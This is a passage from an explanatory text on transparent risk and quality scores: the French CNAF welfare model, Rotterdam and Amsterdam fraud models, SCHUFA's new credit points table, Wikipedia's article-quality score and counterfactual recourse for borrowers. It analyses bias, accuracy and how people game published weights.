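CNAF published each category's odds ratio alongside the share of its households that had a long overpayment. A category with a low odds ratio sometimes has a high overpayment rate. Families that get more than 525 euros a month in family allowance have an odds ratio of 0.8, which suggests a low risk, but 29% of them had a long overpayment, compared with 19% of households with no family allowance. People with an RSA support plan have an odds ratio of 0.9 and an overpayment rate of 30%. These households score highly on other features, such as the total amount they receive, and the odds ratio describes only the difference in risk that remains after accounting for those features. Someone who had only the weights would misjudge who is at risk.

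For the same reason, the weights can't show which groups end up at the top of the list. That took an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which compared all claimants with the 5% who have the highest scores. CNAF gave it to its ethics committee, on which some of the applicants sit, and they put it before the court. The study covers both the 2018 model and the new one. By the applicants' account, the groups over-represented in the top 5% include:

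- people on RSA, the in-work benefit or housing aid, and those who receive more than 600 euros a month
- households with an unemployed adult, or with an income between zero and the minimum wage
- single parents, especially single mothers
- families that receive an allowance for a disabled child
- couples with one or two foreign partners, and households with a member from outside the EU

The new model doesn't include nationality or disability benefits, and it has no separate category for single parents. As in the Dutch student-finance case, other features acted as proxies for these characteristics.

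Single parents make up 43% of the top 5% of risk scores under both the 2018 model and the first of the new models, and 40% under the second new model. Under the 2018 model, they make up 49% of the top 1%.

Single parents do get overpaid more often than other claimants. According to the working group's minutes, 31% of single-parent households had a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, and they accounted for 27% of such overpayments. These figures imply that about 16% of claimant households are headed by single parents. A single-parent household is thus twice as likely as another household to have a long overpayment, but four times as likely to be in the top 5% of risk scores.

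Even an accurate score can produce a gap like that when more people in one group are at high risk, as with the two neighbourhoods in the library example. To test whether this score treats single parents unfairly, auditors would have to compare households with the same score and check whether the single parents were overpaid as often as the rest. If they were overpaid less often, the score exaggerates their risk.

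CNAF could make a rough version of this comparison today. The top 5% of its random sample is 600 files, of which about 260 should belong to single parents. New random files would be better, because the model was fitted to these. But CNAF does not plan to monitor error rates by group. It intends to track how often different groups are checked, how often high scorers go unchecked, and how the model performs against a random draw and against checking whoever receives the most money. The last comparison would be valuable because nobody outside CNAF knows how much the 17 features add to that simple rule.

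In response to critics, CNAF told the ethics committee that over-representation is a statistical observation, not a judgement, and that the features follow the rules of the benefits rather than the kinds of people who claim them. It says that benefits that depend on a fluctuating income produce more errors, and that the score puts less pressure on households with no income than a random draw would, because they have nothing to misreport. The annex partly supports this, showing that 15% of households with no income had a long overpayment, compared with 26% of those earning just under the minimum wage.

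In court, CNAF went further and disputed that its own statistics department's study was reliable or significant. This is hard to accept because, as the applicants point out, the study covered every claimant in 2024. CNAF's stronger argument is that a high score is not the same as a check. The applicants reply that checks triggered by the score reach only about 1.9% of households a year, so nearly all of these checks must fall within the top 5% of scores. CNAF's working group agreed that they do, but this does not show which households staff choose within that 5%.

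Whether the score or the inspectors decide who gets checked is also central to the lawsuit. The applicants argue that the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law because it largely determines who gets checked. CNAF answers that its inspectors decide, using other information and even considering the route they have to drive. The minutes record as evidence that 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more under the 2018 model went unchecked for a year. But they also describe staff as checking nearly every file in the top 1%. Both can be true if more than 1% of files score 0.9 or more. CNAF also imposes a gap of 12 or 18 months between checks, so some of the 37% may have gone unchecked because they weren't yet eligible for another check, not because an inspector chose to skip them.

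The working group noted that single parents' share of the checks would fall if CNAF checked more households. It expected about half of those checked to be single parents if CNAF checked 138,000 households, and 40% to 43% if it checked 690,000. The percentages would look better, but CNAF would check about 280,000 to 300,000 single-parent households instead of 69,000.

### Whether the weights help anyone cheat

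The three questions about gaming (how closely a feature tracks the outcome, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it misleads the operator) have fairly reassuring answers for this model. Nearly all the features are facts that CNAF already uses to calculate benefits. The single mother could lower her score by claiming less in-work benefit or declaring a higher income, but either would lose her money. A claimant who hides a partner to get a larger payment was already lying before anyone published the weights, and the annex gives him little help in avoiding detection.

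Most of the people the score picks out aren't trying to cheat. CNAF classed only 7% of the checks the score triggered in 2024 as fraud. Someone who doesn't know that her student son's summer wages count can't game a rule about them. The annex could help her, because its comments explain where people go wrong, such as forgetting to report that a partner has gone back to work or that a child now earns more than 55% of the minimum wage. CNAF plans to use the model to prevent overpayments as well as find them, and prevention may be the best use of the published weights.

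The rule about corrections is among the exceptions. Its threshold is 150 euros a month, so a claimant who wants to underreport her income now knows that 140 euros won't trigger it. The model is supposed to find overpayments averaging 100 euros a month, so this leaves some room for underreporting. A single correction of any size doesn't trigger this feature either. CNAF could address this without changing the model by verifying a random sample of small corrections.

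People with low scores, like the couple in the example, can also see that the score is very unlikely to lead to a visit from an inspector. Because CNAF has frozen the weights for several years, that will remain true for a while. But these people receive little that they could overclaim, and the score is only one of CNAF's ways of finding errors. In 2024 it accounted for 166,000 of 31.5 million checks. Most of the others were automatic comparisons with the records of other public bodies, which don't depend on the score. The purely random checks, at 6,000 a year among 13.8 million households, are too few to deter anyone.

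The minimum time between checks may be more useful to a cheat than any of the weights. CNAF also announces in its note that, from March 2026, at least 24 months will pass between two checks based on the score. A household that has just had one therefore knows not to expect another score-based check for two years, whatever it does to its score.

All this is inferred from the features. Nobody has yet published figures on whether claimants changed what they declare after January 2026, and it would be hard to tell, because the switch to pre-filled declarations is changing the pattern of errors at the same time. Still, the case for secrecy looks weak here. CNAF seems to have concluded the same about the new model, which makes its defence of secrecy for the 2018 model harder to understand. The 2018 model no longer scores anyone, so claimants can't gain much by studying it unless its weights resemble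 the new ones, which CNAF has already published.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score combined 315 features through 500 decision trees. The effect of any one feature depended on the others, so reporters could not have understood the score from a list of weights or odds ratios alone. Braun and colleagues ran the trained model and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some features were caseworkers' impressions of people, including their appearance.

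In France, anyone with the annex and a calculator can do the same kind of test, an advantage of a readable model that doesn't depend on reporters winning access. But without error rates by group, neither the Rotterdam reporters nor the French applicants could show whether a fact raised the score by too much. Outcome data from Rotterdam would have been harder to trust anyway, because the city trained its model on people its staff had investigated, while CNAF used random checks.

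MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in June 2025 on Amsterdam's attempt to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The city built a model, Smart Check, to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It used 15 features, excluding sex and nationality, and people could read the effect of each feature as a curve. The city consulted outside experts and a council of welfare clients, which opposed the project, and tested the model for bias before using it.

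The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then gave some past cases more influence in the training data and others less, which largely removed the gap in testing. When the city tried the revised model on real applications for three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating.

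Amsterdam's Smart Check model was readable, and none of its few features was obviously objectionable. An auditor who studied the model's curves before the pilot would have had little reason to predict that its bias would change direction. The city discovered the change by comparing the model's flags with what investigators found, and dropped Smart Check in November 2023.

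## A credit bureau replaces a secret score with a published points table

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a score that people can work out for themselves by adding up points for twelve features, which SCHUFA calls criteria. The score is readable, like the models CNAF and Amsterdam built to help officials choose whom to check, and it affects nearly every adult in the country. SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people. Some 11,000 businesses can ask it about a customer before they lend money, sign a phone contract or ship goods on account, according to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026).

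### From more than fifty scores to one

Before that, consumers couldn't see the score that a bank used to judge them. SCHUFA's managers described the old system to journalists at a 2024 briefing, which heise online covered in *NextGen Scoring*. The company had more than 50 scores. Six covered whole industries, such as banks or mail order, and others served particular transactions or single customers. People who asked for their own data saw a different number, the basic score. Tanja Birkholz, its chief executive, called this score a weighted average that "does not actually play a role" in decisions. Customers could see the complete algorithm only if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

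In 2022 SCHUFA put a simulator online to explain how it scored people. Basic Thinking (2022) wrote that the tool gave only a superficial explanation, and Birkholz later admitted that it could never have been "completely satisfactory". When people asked how a new contract would affect their score, SCHUFA could only answer that the effect depended on the individual case.

SCHUFA started work on a simpler score that year and hoped to launch it by the end of 2024, but did not do so until March 2026. SCHUFA presents the change as voluntary, but rulings by the EU's highest court had made the old secrecy hard to maintain, as Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Huertas says the old scores used about 250 pieces of data, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, gives roughly 100 criteria.

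### One person's points

Take an invented 22-year-old who opened a bank account with an overdraft at 18 and moved to a new city for work four months ago. She has no credit card, has never taken out a loan and pays her bills on time. Her score is the sum of the last column:

| Feature | Fewest points | Most points | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100: settled less than a year ago | 264: none | 264 |
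| Age of oldest bank contract | 0: under 3 months | 69: 20 years or more | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0: under 6 months | 81: 15 years or more | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0: under 7 months | 94: 20 years or more | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0: under a year | 36: over 2 years, or no credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 117: none | 117 |
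| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0: four or more | 99: none or one | 99 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0: three or more | 66: none | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0: over 6 years | 61: up to 3 years, or no loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0: still open, or ended badly | 19: repaid | 9 |
| Mortgage | 0: none | 55: has or guarantees one | 0 |
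| Identity check | 0: none reported | 38: reported | 38 |
| **Total** | **100** | **999** | **737** |

SCHUFA groups the totals into classes. Expatica, a website for expatriates, lists them as "outstanding" from 776 points, "good" from 709, "acceptable" from 642 and "sufficient" below that. The young woman is in the "good" class. If she had spent the past ten years at one address, she would have 63 more points, and her total of 800 would put her in the "outstanding" class.

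A person with an unpaid debt that a creditor has reported gets no score. SCHUFA instead tells the business requesting it that a default exists. Once the debt is settled, the person gets 100 points instead of 264, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years.

The exact total sometimes depends on small print. For example, SCHUFA moves people from the "seven months" step to the "one year" step for time at their address only after one year and 31 days. It also lowers a person's score for 12 months when a debt collector asks about them, but its explanation of payment defaults doesn't give the number of points.

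### What the simplification did to accuracy

SCHUFA kept logistic regression, the method behind its old scores, and ruled out more complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. The main change was to remove most of the interactions between features, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, applying for a credit card might suggest financial trouble in someone who opened a first account last month but mean very little in someone who has banked for twenty years. A model with many interactions can predict better, but it can't assign a fixed number of points to a card application.

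In the old scores, a single application for a card could change six features. André Muhle, who runs SCHUFA's department for decision strategies, promised that it would change at most two or three in the new one. This holds in the published table, where a first credit card affects the points for card age and for recent inquiries and contracts, and also those for the age of the oldest bank contract if the person had no such contract before.

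The designers also wanted each feature's effect to run in one direction. Muhle gave the number of bank contracts as an example of a feature that didn't meet this requirement. The risk hardly rose through the fifth contract, then got worse with the sixth. The final twelve features include neither this number nor the number of credit cards, which SCHUFA considered hard to explain.

The effects still aren't all in the same direction, because people who lack a product also get points. Having no credit card is worth 24 points, since SCHUFA sees no credit risk in that. A new card is worth nothing for six months, then 14 points, then 23 after a year and 59 after five. If the 22-year-old got her first card, she would lose 24 points for card age and 35 for the new contract, and her score would drop to 678. After a year she would still be one point worse off than if she had never applied, but after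 five years she would be 35 points better off.

SCHUFA had built the old industry scores in 2016 on data from 2014. Muhle said that newer data alone would have brought "a significant improvement" in accuracy, but that dropping the features that were hard to explain lowered selectivity again, so SCHUFA would end up at about the old level.

By Muhle's own account, simplifying the score lost roughly as much accuracy as SCHUFA had gained from years of newer data. The fair comparison is with a complicated model fitted to the same new data, and SCHUFA doesn't appear to have published one. It is also unclear whether "the old level" means the accuracy of the old scores when they were new or their accuracy now, after people's borrowing habits have changed.

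No validation figures seem to be public, neither an AUC nor default rates for people with different totals. Huertas reports SCHUFA's statement that tests by business customers confirmed the score's accuracy, but without numbers. SCHUFA has said that 83% of consumers stay in the same class under the new score, while 9% rise and 8% fall. The two systems therefore mostly agree, but both could be wrong about the same people.

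### Which score lenders use

According to SCHUFA, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new one at launch. Only eight of its 100 largest customers had switched, so the share of credit decisions based on the new score is probably well below a quarter. SCHUFA expected to reach half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, by the end of 2026. It doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they change scores, and SCHUFA has given them until the end of 2028 to switch.

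For most applicants, then, the published points may have little to do with the score the bank sees. In Jäger's article, Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia asked which score would apply in the meantime and how it would be calculated. Even a bank that has switched can add its own information, such as income, and it sets its own cut-off. The young woman can calculate that she has 737 points but can't tell from this whether she will get a loan.

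In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA offers other models besides the public score, including one for mortgages, as Hesse describes. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores invisible. SCHUFA denied being less open than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). The trade magazine IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) argued that the additional scores undermine the trust SCHUFA was trying to win.

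SCHUFA had partly disclosed its intentions in 2024, when its managers said that "one score for all" would not replace the most individual models. But the finding suggests a drawback of publishing that accuracy figures don't measure. Huertas advises financial firms to check whether twelve features are enough or whether they also need other data or models. If a lender finds the public score too coarse and buys a secret one as a supplement, the applicant can see only part of the basis for the decision, and perhaps the less important part.

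Since 20 November 2026, a new German law has required SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa*. In June, consumer advocates had asked whether the law would reliably cover every score that outside companies supply.

### Complaints about the new score

The advocates were the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). From March to May 2026, its advice centres collected detailed accounts of especially striking cases, which vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) sorts by subject. The federation notes that these cases can't show how common any problem is, either among people who ask for advice or among the public.

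Many of the complaints concern downgrades. People who had done nothing differently found that their rating had fallen from outstanding to good or acceptable. One man had a score of 695 despite having more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts. When people asked SCHUFA for reasons, some got only general explanations and at least one got no answer.

The man with the savings can find part of his answer in the table, which has no row for savings or income. The downgrades are harder to explain because SCHUFA hasn't published the old formula. Someone can see from the new points why he has 695 today, but not why he did better in February. If SCHUFA's 8% figure applies to everyone on file, more than five million people fell by a class. SCHUFA says most of them moved from outstanding to good, and that old percentages and new points aren't comparable.

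Other people objected to losing points for shopping around, and the table partly supports them. If the 22-year-old moves to a cheaper bank, the new account takes 35 points off her score for a year, which lowers it to 702 and moves her from "good" to "acceptable". She may also lose the 23 points for her old account, because data protection rules limit how long a closed contract can count. SCHUFA says it is working on this. Changing a phone contract does less harm, because the first inquiry from outside banking in a year takes nothing off. The second takes off 28 points and the third another 31.

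But people can't fully control how many inquiries they collect. Each business decides whether to ask SCHUFA about a customer who wants to pay by invoice, and its decision may depend on the amount or the number of orders. A customer can't tell at the checkout whether the purchase will change her points, although she can add them up afterwards.

SCHUFA's answer to the shoppers is that inquiries now make up about 20% of the score, half their weight in the bank score, and that all inquiries of one kind within 28 days count as one. The table is consistent with the 20% figure, since the two rows for inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points, or 22%.

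A 22-year-old man told advisers that the score treated ordinary facts of being young as risks. SCHUFA replies that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are in the top two classes. Both can be right. Age isn't a feature, but a 22-year-old can't have a bank contract that is twenty years old. One who has banked since 18 gets 46 points less than the maximum for that row, and at least 22 less for a credit card. With a clean record and a long-standing address, they can still comfortably be rated outstanding. It is harder for those who also move house and change banks, as young people often do. In Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, a consumer advice centre similarly said that the complaint was only partly justified.

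Someone who has never had a card or a loan can still reach 877 points if she has an old current account with an overdraft, even if she never uses the overdraft. This weakens another complaint, that the score rewards people for living on credit.

The published points table helped one man judge how much an error in his record mattered. SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address and would correct it only if he paid for a certificate from the registration office. The table's row for addresses runs from 0 to 94 points, so he could work out what the certificate was worth to him, which he would have had to guess under the old system.

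### Gaming with SCHUFA's approval

About half of SCHUFA's points are hard to manipulate. A clean payment record is worth 264, and up to 244 more depend on how long someone has had a bank contract, a credit card and an address, a history that takes years to build. The American trick of joining a stranger's old account wouldn't work with current accounts either, because SCHUFA ignores accounts that a person uses but doesn't hold.

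Many of the remaining points depend on timing. Someone who opens three current accounts in the same four weeks gets 82 points in the row for accounts and cards, but none if she spreads them over the year. She is no more likely to pay her bills if she opens them together, so by the definition used so far, choosing the dates to gain points is gaming. Yet SCHUFA advises people who want new products to apply for them within a limited period.

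There is a good reason for the rule, since comparing offers could lower people's old scores even though it is a weak predictor of whether they will repay. But the rule covers new contracts as well as inquiries, so it also helps someone who plans to get three cards quickly and run up debts on all of them.

SCHUFA also tells people to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. This raises their score because the table counts loans and has no row for the amount borrowed. A person who takes out one loan instead of three for the same total scores higher, though she is hardly a safer borrower. If she spreads the large loan over more than six years, she loses 61 points for its length and may score no better than she would have with three.

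The federation's cases also include people who felt forced to make choices that suited the score, such as staying with a provider. Suppose a man keeps an expensive bank account only for the points. This is gaming too, although he deceives nobody, and he loses by it because he pays more in fees without becoming more reliable. It might be the most common kind of gaming that a published credit score produces. If many people did the same, an old account would also be a weaker sign of a steady customer.

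Neither vzbv's analysis nor SCHUFA's explanations describe anyone faking a feature, but it would be early for such cases. Few large lenders were using the score at launch, and it changes only once a quarter, so people have had little to gain and few chances to experiment.

SCHUFA named "influenceability" as one of its principles for the new score, along with explainability, transparency and fairness. This principle can conflict with protecting the score from gaming. Björkegren and colleagues made their score robust by giving less weight to features people could easily change, whereas SCHUFA wants people to be able to change their scores. The two aims are compatible only when the change that raises a person's score also makes them a better credit risk, as paying bills on time presumably does.

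### Adding up is not the same as checking

One man asked his advice centre, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA says that people who have moved recently run into payment difficulties more often. That may well be true, and it would justify some points for a stable address, but it doesn't justify giving 94. To tell whether 94 is right, outsiders would need to know how often recent movers default compared with other people who match them on the remaining eleven features.

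SCHUFA gives 55 points for a mortgage because banks check mortgage applicants very carefully and usually lend only to people with stable finances. The points therefore mostly reflect a bank's earlier decision to approve someone. That is a reasonable basis for prediction, but it means one lender's decision, right or wrong, makes the next lender's approval more likely.

SCHUFA has published only the points, not the scale that relates them to the probability of default, so readers can't work out how likely someone with 737 points is to default. CNAF, by contrast, published overpayment rates next to its odds ratios.

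The old scores were percentages, and SCHUFA says it replaced them with points for clarity. Points are easier to add, but a score of 737 can't be checked against outcomes the way a stated chance of repayment can. Of all the people rated at 98%, about 98 in 100 should repay. SCHUFA could make its scores testable again by publishing how many people in each score class later defaulted, with separate figures for young people and those who had just moved. This would reveal no way to game the score that the points table hasn't already revealed.

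## Advice on raising a score: Wikipedia article quality and loan refusals

SCHUFA advises borrowers how to time their applications so that they lose fewer points. Wikipedia's editors can get similar advice on improving articles, based on a score whose weights are also public. Editors earn nothing from a better score and few of them want to cheat, so Wikipedia is a good place to see what happens when well-meaning people follow the weights.

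### A quality score for 300 languages

Editors grade Wikipedia articles by hand. On English Wikipedia the grades run from "stub", often a sentence or two, up to "featured article", which other editors must approve in a review. But articles change faster than anyone can regrade them, and some language editions have no grading scheme at all. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, therefore built a model that gives any article in any language a score between 0 and 1. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Research:Prioritization of Wikipedia Articles/Language-Agnostic Quality* describes two versions. The second, from January 2022, has six features:

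| Feature | How the model measures it | Minimum for full marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Square root of the number of characters | 100 (10,000 characters) | 0.395 |
| References | Number, divided by the length measure | 0.15 | 0.181 |
| Sections | Number of headings, divided by the length measure | 0.10 | 0.123 |
| Links to other articles | Square root of the number, divided by the length measure | 0.10 | 0.115 |
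| Images, video and audio | Number | 2 | 0.114 |
| Categories | Number | 5 | 0.070 |

An article gets full marks for a feature if it matches the top 5% of articles in its language, or the minimum in the table where that is higher. Below that level it gets a proportional share. For example, if the top articles have 14 categories, an article with five gets 5/14 of the 0.070 for categories.

The designers wanted features that a program can count in every language without understanding the text, and that editors can change. The second requirement follows *Tell Me More* (Warncke-Wang, Cosley and Riedl, 2013), which called for "actionable" models, whose features point directly to ways of improving an article. The model therefore leaves out edit history. The number of people who have worked on an article is a good sign of its quality, but an editor can't do much with advice that more people should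 have worked on it.

The first version counted references, headings and images, so an editor who added five unsourced paragraphs gained points for length and lost none for the missing sources. Dividing the counts by length fixes this, because adding text without references now lowers the value of the reference feature. But if every feature were a density, a three-line article with a footnote and a picture could match a featured article, so the designers kept length in the model and gave it the largest weight.

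According to the page, rule-based scores are transparent, but their simplicity could produce "undesirable feedback loops if incorporated into editing workflows". Editors would work on whatever the model counts, and scores would rise, but nobody could tell from the scores whether the articles had improved.

### What simplicity did to accuracy

In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages*, Das, Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared the model's results with editors' grades for 12,640 English and 12,864 French articles. They ran two other models on the same articles. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained separately for each language on the same six features. The other was ORES, an older Wikimedia service whose models also use language-specific features.

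| | English: exact grade | English: within one grade | French: exact grade | French: within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 40.9% | 82.4% | 40.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest, same features | 51.7% | 85.2% | 51.6% | 83.8% |
| ORES | 58.6% | 89.9% | 50.9% | 83.0% |

There are six grades, equally common in the sample, so guessing would get about 17% exactly right. In English, the published weights fall 17.7 percentage points short of ORES. The random forest recovers 10.8 of those points using the same features, so most of the loss seems to come from using one fixed weighted average everywhere, and less from restricting the model to features that editors can change. In French, restricting the model to the six features doesn't reduce accuracy, since the random forest slightly beats ORES.

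Das and colleagues tested only English and French, two of the largest editions, although the model was meant above all for small ones. A model that works on one edition may fail on another, as Warncke-Wang's earlier five-feature model did. *Tell Me More*, a summary of his work by his research group, GroupLens, reports that the model graded 42.5% of English articles exactly right on a seven-grade scale, against 48.3% for a more complex model. The five-feature model failed on Norwegian and Swedish Wikipedia because editors there use fewer footnotes. Those who followed advice from a tool built on it would have adopted the citation habits of English Wikipedia.

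*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a different approach to openness, a service that let volunteers choose training data, commission a model and question its results. By then the service ran 110 models for 44 languages, and anyone could ask it to score any edit. The code and training data were public, but editors learned about the models mostly by trying them on pages they knew. The Wikimedia Foundation still runs the old ORES quality models without retraining them, and it now runs the six-feature model on the platform that replaced ORES. In 2024 it also began refitting the six-feature model to features taken from the finished web page instead of the source text, so the weights in use may no longer match the published ones exactly.

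### The quickest way to a better article score

After the second version came out, its designer presented it to colleagues who organise editing campaigns, and they wanted to know what work each article most needed. According to his work log at the Wikimedia Foundation, he then changed the model's web page to show how an article scored on each feature. He also wrote a small program for English Wikipedia that shows an article's predicted score and suggests where it most needs improvement. This put the score into the editing workflow, a use the documentation had warned about.

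Take an invented article of 2,500 characters, roughly 400 words, on a wiki where the minimum thresholds apply. It has five references, three headings, sixteen links, two categories and no images, and it scores 0.512. An editor with a free evening could do any of the following:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add two images | +0.114 |
| Write 2,400 more characters, with enough references, headings and links to keep their densities | +0.079 |
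| Add three references | +0.060 |
| Add two headings | +0.049 |
| Write 2,400 more characters, with enough headings and links but no new references | +0.045 |
| Add three categories | +0.042 |
| Delete 475 characters but keep every reference, heading and link | +0.012 |
| Write 2,400 more characters and nothing else | −0.003 |

Lengthening the article from 2,500 to 4,900 raises the square root of its length from 50 to 70, where 100 earns full marks. This adds 0.2 × 0.395 = 0.079 to the score. The density of references falls from 5/50 to 5/70, or from 67% of the threshold to 48%, which takes off 0.034 and leaves the net change of +0.045.

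Adding two pictures raises the score two and a half times as much, and an editor can find them in minutes. That may be good advice for an article about a bridge, but in an article about a theorem or a tax law, the pictures will probably be decoration. The model gives weight to images because editors who work carefully on an article also tend to illustrate it, but adding pictures on a tool's advice doesn't require that care.

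The last two rows show a worse problem. Nearly doubling the article with accurate prose, but no new references, headings or links, slightly lowers its score, while cutting a fifth of the text slightly raises it. Some of this is intended, since new claims on Wikipedia are supposed to have sources. But the model treats padding and essential sentences alike, so deleting either raises the score.

If the editor makes all the quick changes, adding nine links as well as the images, references, headings and categories, the score rises to 0.80 without the editor writing a new sentence. An article four times as long, with ten references, seven headings, 64 links and five categories but no images, scores only 0.76. Thresholds are usually higher on large editions, so two images would add less to the score there.

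The phrase "most needs improvement" also has several possible meanings, and the weights don't determine which one a tool should use. In Das and colleagues' example, the English article on Catalan rumba had 3,434 characters, three references, three headings, 41 links, one category and no images. Measured against the minimum thresholds, images are furthest below the standard. Length has the most points left to gain (0.164, against 0.119 for references and 0.114 for images). Adding categories or images would probably raise the score most per minute of work.

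The weights are also too unstable to serve as a guide to what matters. In the first version, images had a weight of 0.015, with full marks at five or more, so one image added at most 0.003 to the score. In the second version, one image adds up to 0.057, nineteen times as much. The increase came about because the designers stopped counting flags, icons and other images that templates insert automatically, and the remaining images predicted quality better, not because readers had come to care more about pictures.

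The designers almost used the number of templates, which are reusable blocks of wiki code, as a feature. They found that articles with more templates tended to be worse, because many templates are warnings that an article lacks sources or neutrality. In the log, the designer mentions penalising warning templates in a possible third version. That could improve prediction, but a tool built on it would show editors that they can raise the score by deleting the warning.

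None of the six features measures whether the text is true. Sage Ross, who works for a charity that trains students to edit Wikipedia, writes in *WikiAnnotate* (2026) that ORES's quality model similarly can't tell excellent writing by an experienced editor from an AI imitation of it. Language models can easily produce the headings, links and footnotes that such quality models count, but they are much worse at representing what a particular source says, and human readers often miss those errors too.

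### Do editors accept suggestions uncritically?

Participants in a contest called Wikipedia Pages Wanting Photos compete to illustrate articles. In one campaign, 600 people added images to 85,000 pages. According to its Wikipedia page, the Irish part of the 2021 contest offered prizes, set no limit on how many files one person could use, and told participants not to "deface" articles with photos. The contest didn't use the quality score, but like the score's image feature, it rewarded adding images.

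That year's experience on English Wikipedia influenced a feature for newcomers that suggests images, one at a time, for articles that have none. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Growth/Personalized first day/Structured tasks/Add an image* explains that the feature's developers wanted "quality gates", such as a daily limit or extra instructions for people who accept too many suggestions or decide too quickly. In several tests, 65% to 80% of the suggested images were suitable, so an editor who accepted every suggestion would regularly be wrong.

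The early figures on this are limited. In the first two weeks, 34 of 97 newcomers accepted every suggestion they dealt with, but most of the 97 had dealt with only one. Among the 21 with at least two recorded decisions, eight accepted every time. If everyone had accepted at the average rate of 42%, independently each time, fewer than four would have done so. Some people may therefore accept out of habit. But the count also includes people who returned to the same image to fix a caption, and the developers were not alarmed.

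Other editors undid 13 of the 69 image edits (19%) within 48 hours. For a similar feature that suggests links between articles, they undid 4 of 209 (2%). Newcomers can handle a link suggestion with little more than a yes or no, but an image also needs a caption, and that step seems to have confused some of them.

How a suggestion is displayed affects how carefully people judge it. When a prototype showed a suggested image already in place, some testers thought it was part of the article. When it showed the image separately, next to its description, testers looked at both more carefully. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Structured tasks*, people testing the link feature seemed to think more critically once they saw a list of possible reasons for rejecting a suggestion. The Foundation's current design guidance, *Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, says editors should be told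 that suggestions can be wrong, and gives an example that invites them to add, reject or skip an image.

Suggestions can also help. The Wikimedia Foundation reports that in a 2025 experiment on English Wikipedia, link suggestions on the mobile site made edits 19.6% less likely to be undone by others and newcomers 33.7% more likely to make a lasting first edit. After all newcomers got the feature in September 2025, the share of registered newer editors' edits that survived for 48 hours rose only from 82.9% to 83.7%, according to the Foundation's *Product Analytics*. There was no control group, so even that rise may have had another cause.

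Another feature asks people for a source when they add new text without one. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that people who saw the request were 2.2 times as likely to add new content that had a reference and survived for 48 hours. The quality score also favours references, but an editor who learns from it that an article is three references short can put them anywhere. The request is about a claim she has just written, and she presumably knows where she got it.

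In all these experiments, an edit counts as good if nobody undoes it within two days. That is a better test than the score, because people have a chance to object. But a useless link or a footnote to the wrong book can easily survive for two days if nobody checks it.

### Telling refused borrowers what to change

Bad advice can harm a refused borrower more than a Wikipedia editor, because the borrower may change jobs or empty a pension account to follow it, while the editor loses an evening. The usual starting point for advising borrowers is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), which proposes telling people the smallest change in their features that would have led to a different decision. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The explanation is meant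 to help her understand the decision, contest it, or do better next time, and the lender doesn't have to publish its weights.

To find such a change, a computer searches for features x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real features, f is the scoring model and y′ is the score she needs. The first part penalises any x′ that misses that score, and raising λ makes the penalty stricter. The second part, d, is the distance between x′ and her real features. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much people typically differ on that feature (its median absolute deviation) so that pounds and years are comparable, then add up the results.

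For example, a lender might add an applicant's salary to five times her savings and lend to anyone whose total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so she could qualify by earning $25,000 more or saving $5,000 more. If salaries typically differ by $15,000 and savings by $10,000, dividing each change by the typical difference gives distances of 1.67 and 0.5, so the method recommends saving.

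If the lender gives her both options, it discloses its rule, because she can see that a dollar of savings counts as much as five dollars of salary and can work out the cut-off from her own figures. Real models have more features, but a lender that wants to keep its weights secret still has to limit the advice it gives.

A search like this sometimes finds impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, let the operator specify which features a person can change, in which direction and how far. Their program then finds the least burdensome set of allowed changes that leads to acceptance, or proves that no such set exists.

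That proof is useful to auditors. In the library's model, a borrower with three late returns and a new card has a 66% chance of returning her laptop late. Signing up for reminders lowers it to 56%, and it falls to 45% once the card is no longer new. All three figures are above the 40% at which the library asks for a deposit, so no advice can help her avoid the deposit until her late returns are more than a year old. An auditor with the weights and enough records could count the people in this position and check whether some groups have more of them.

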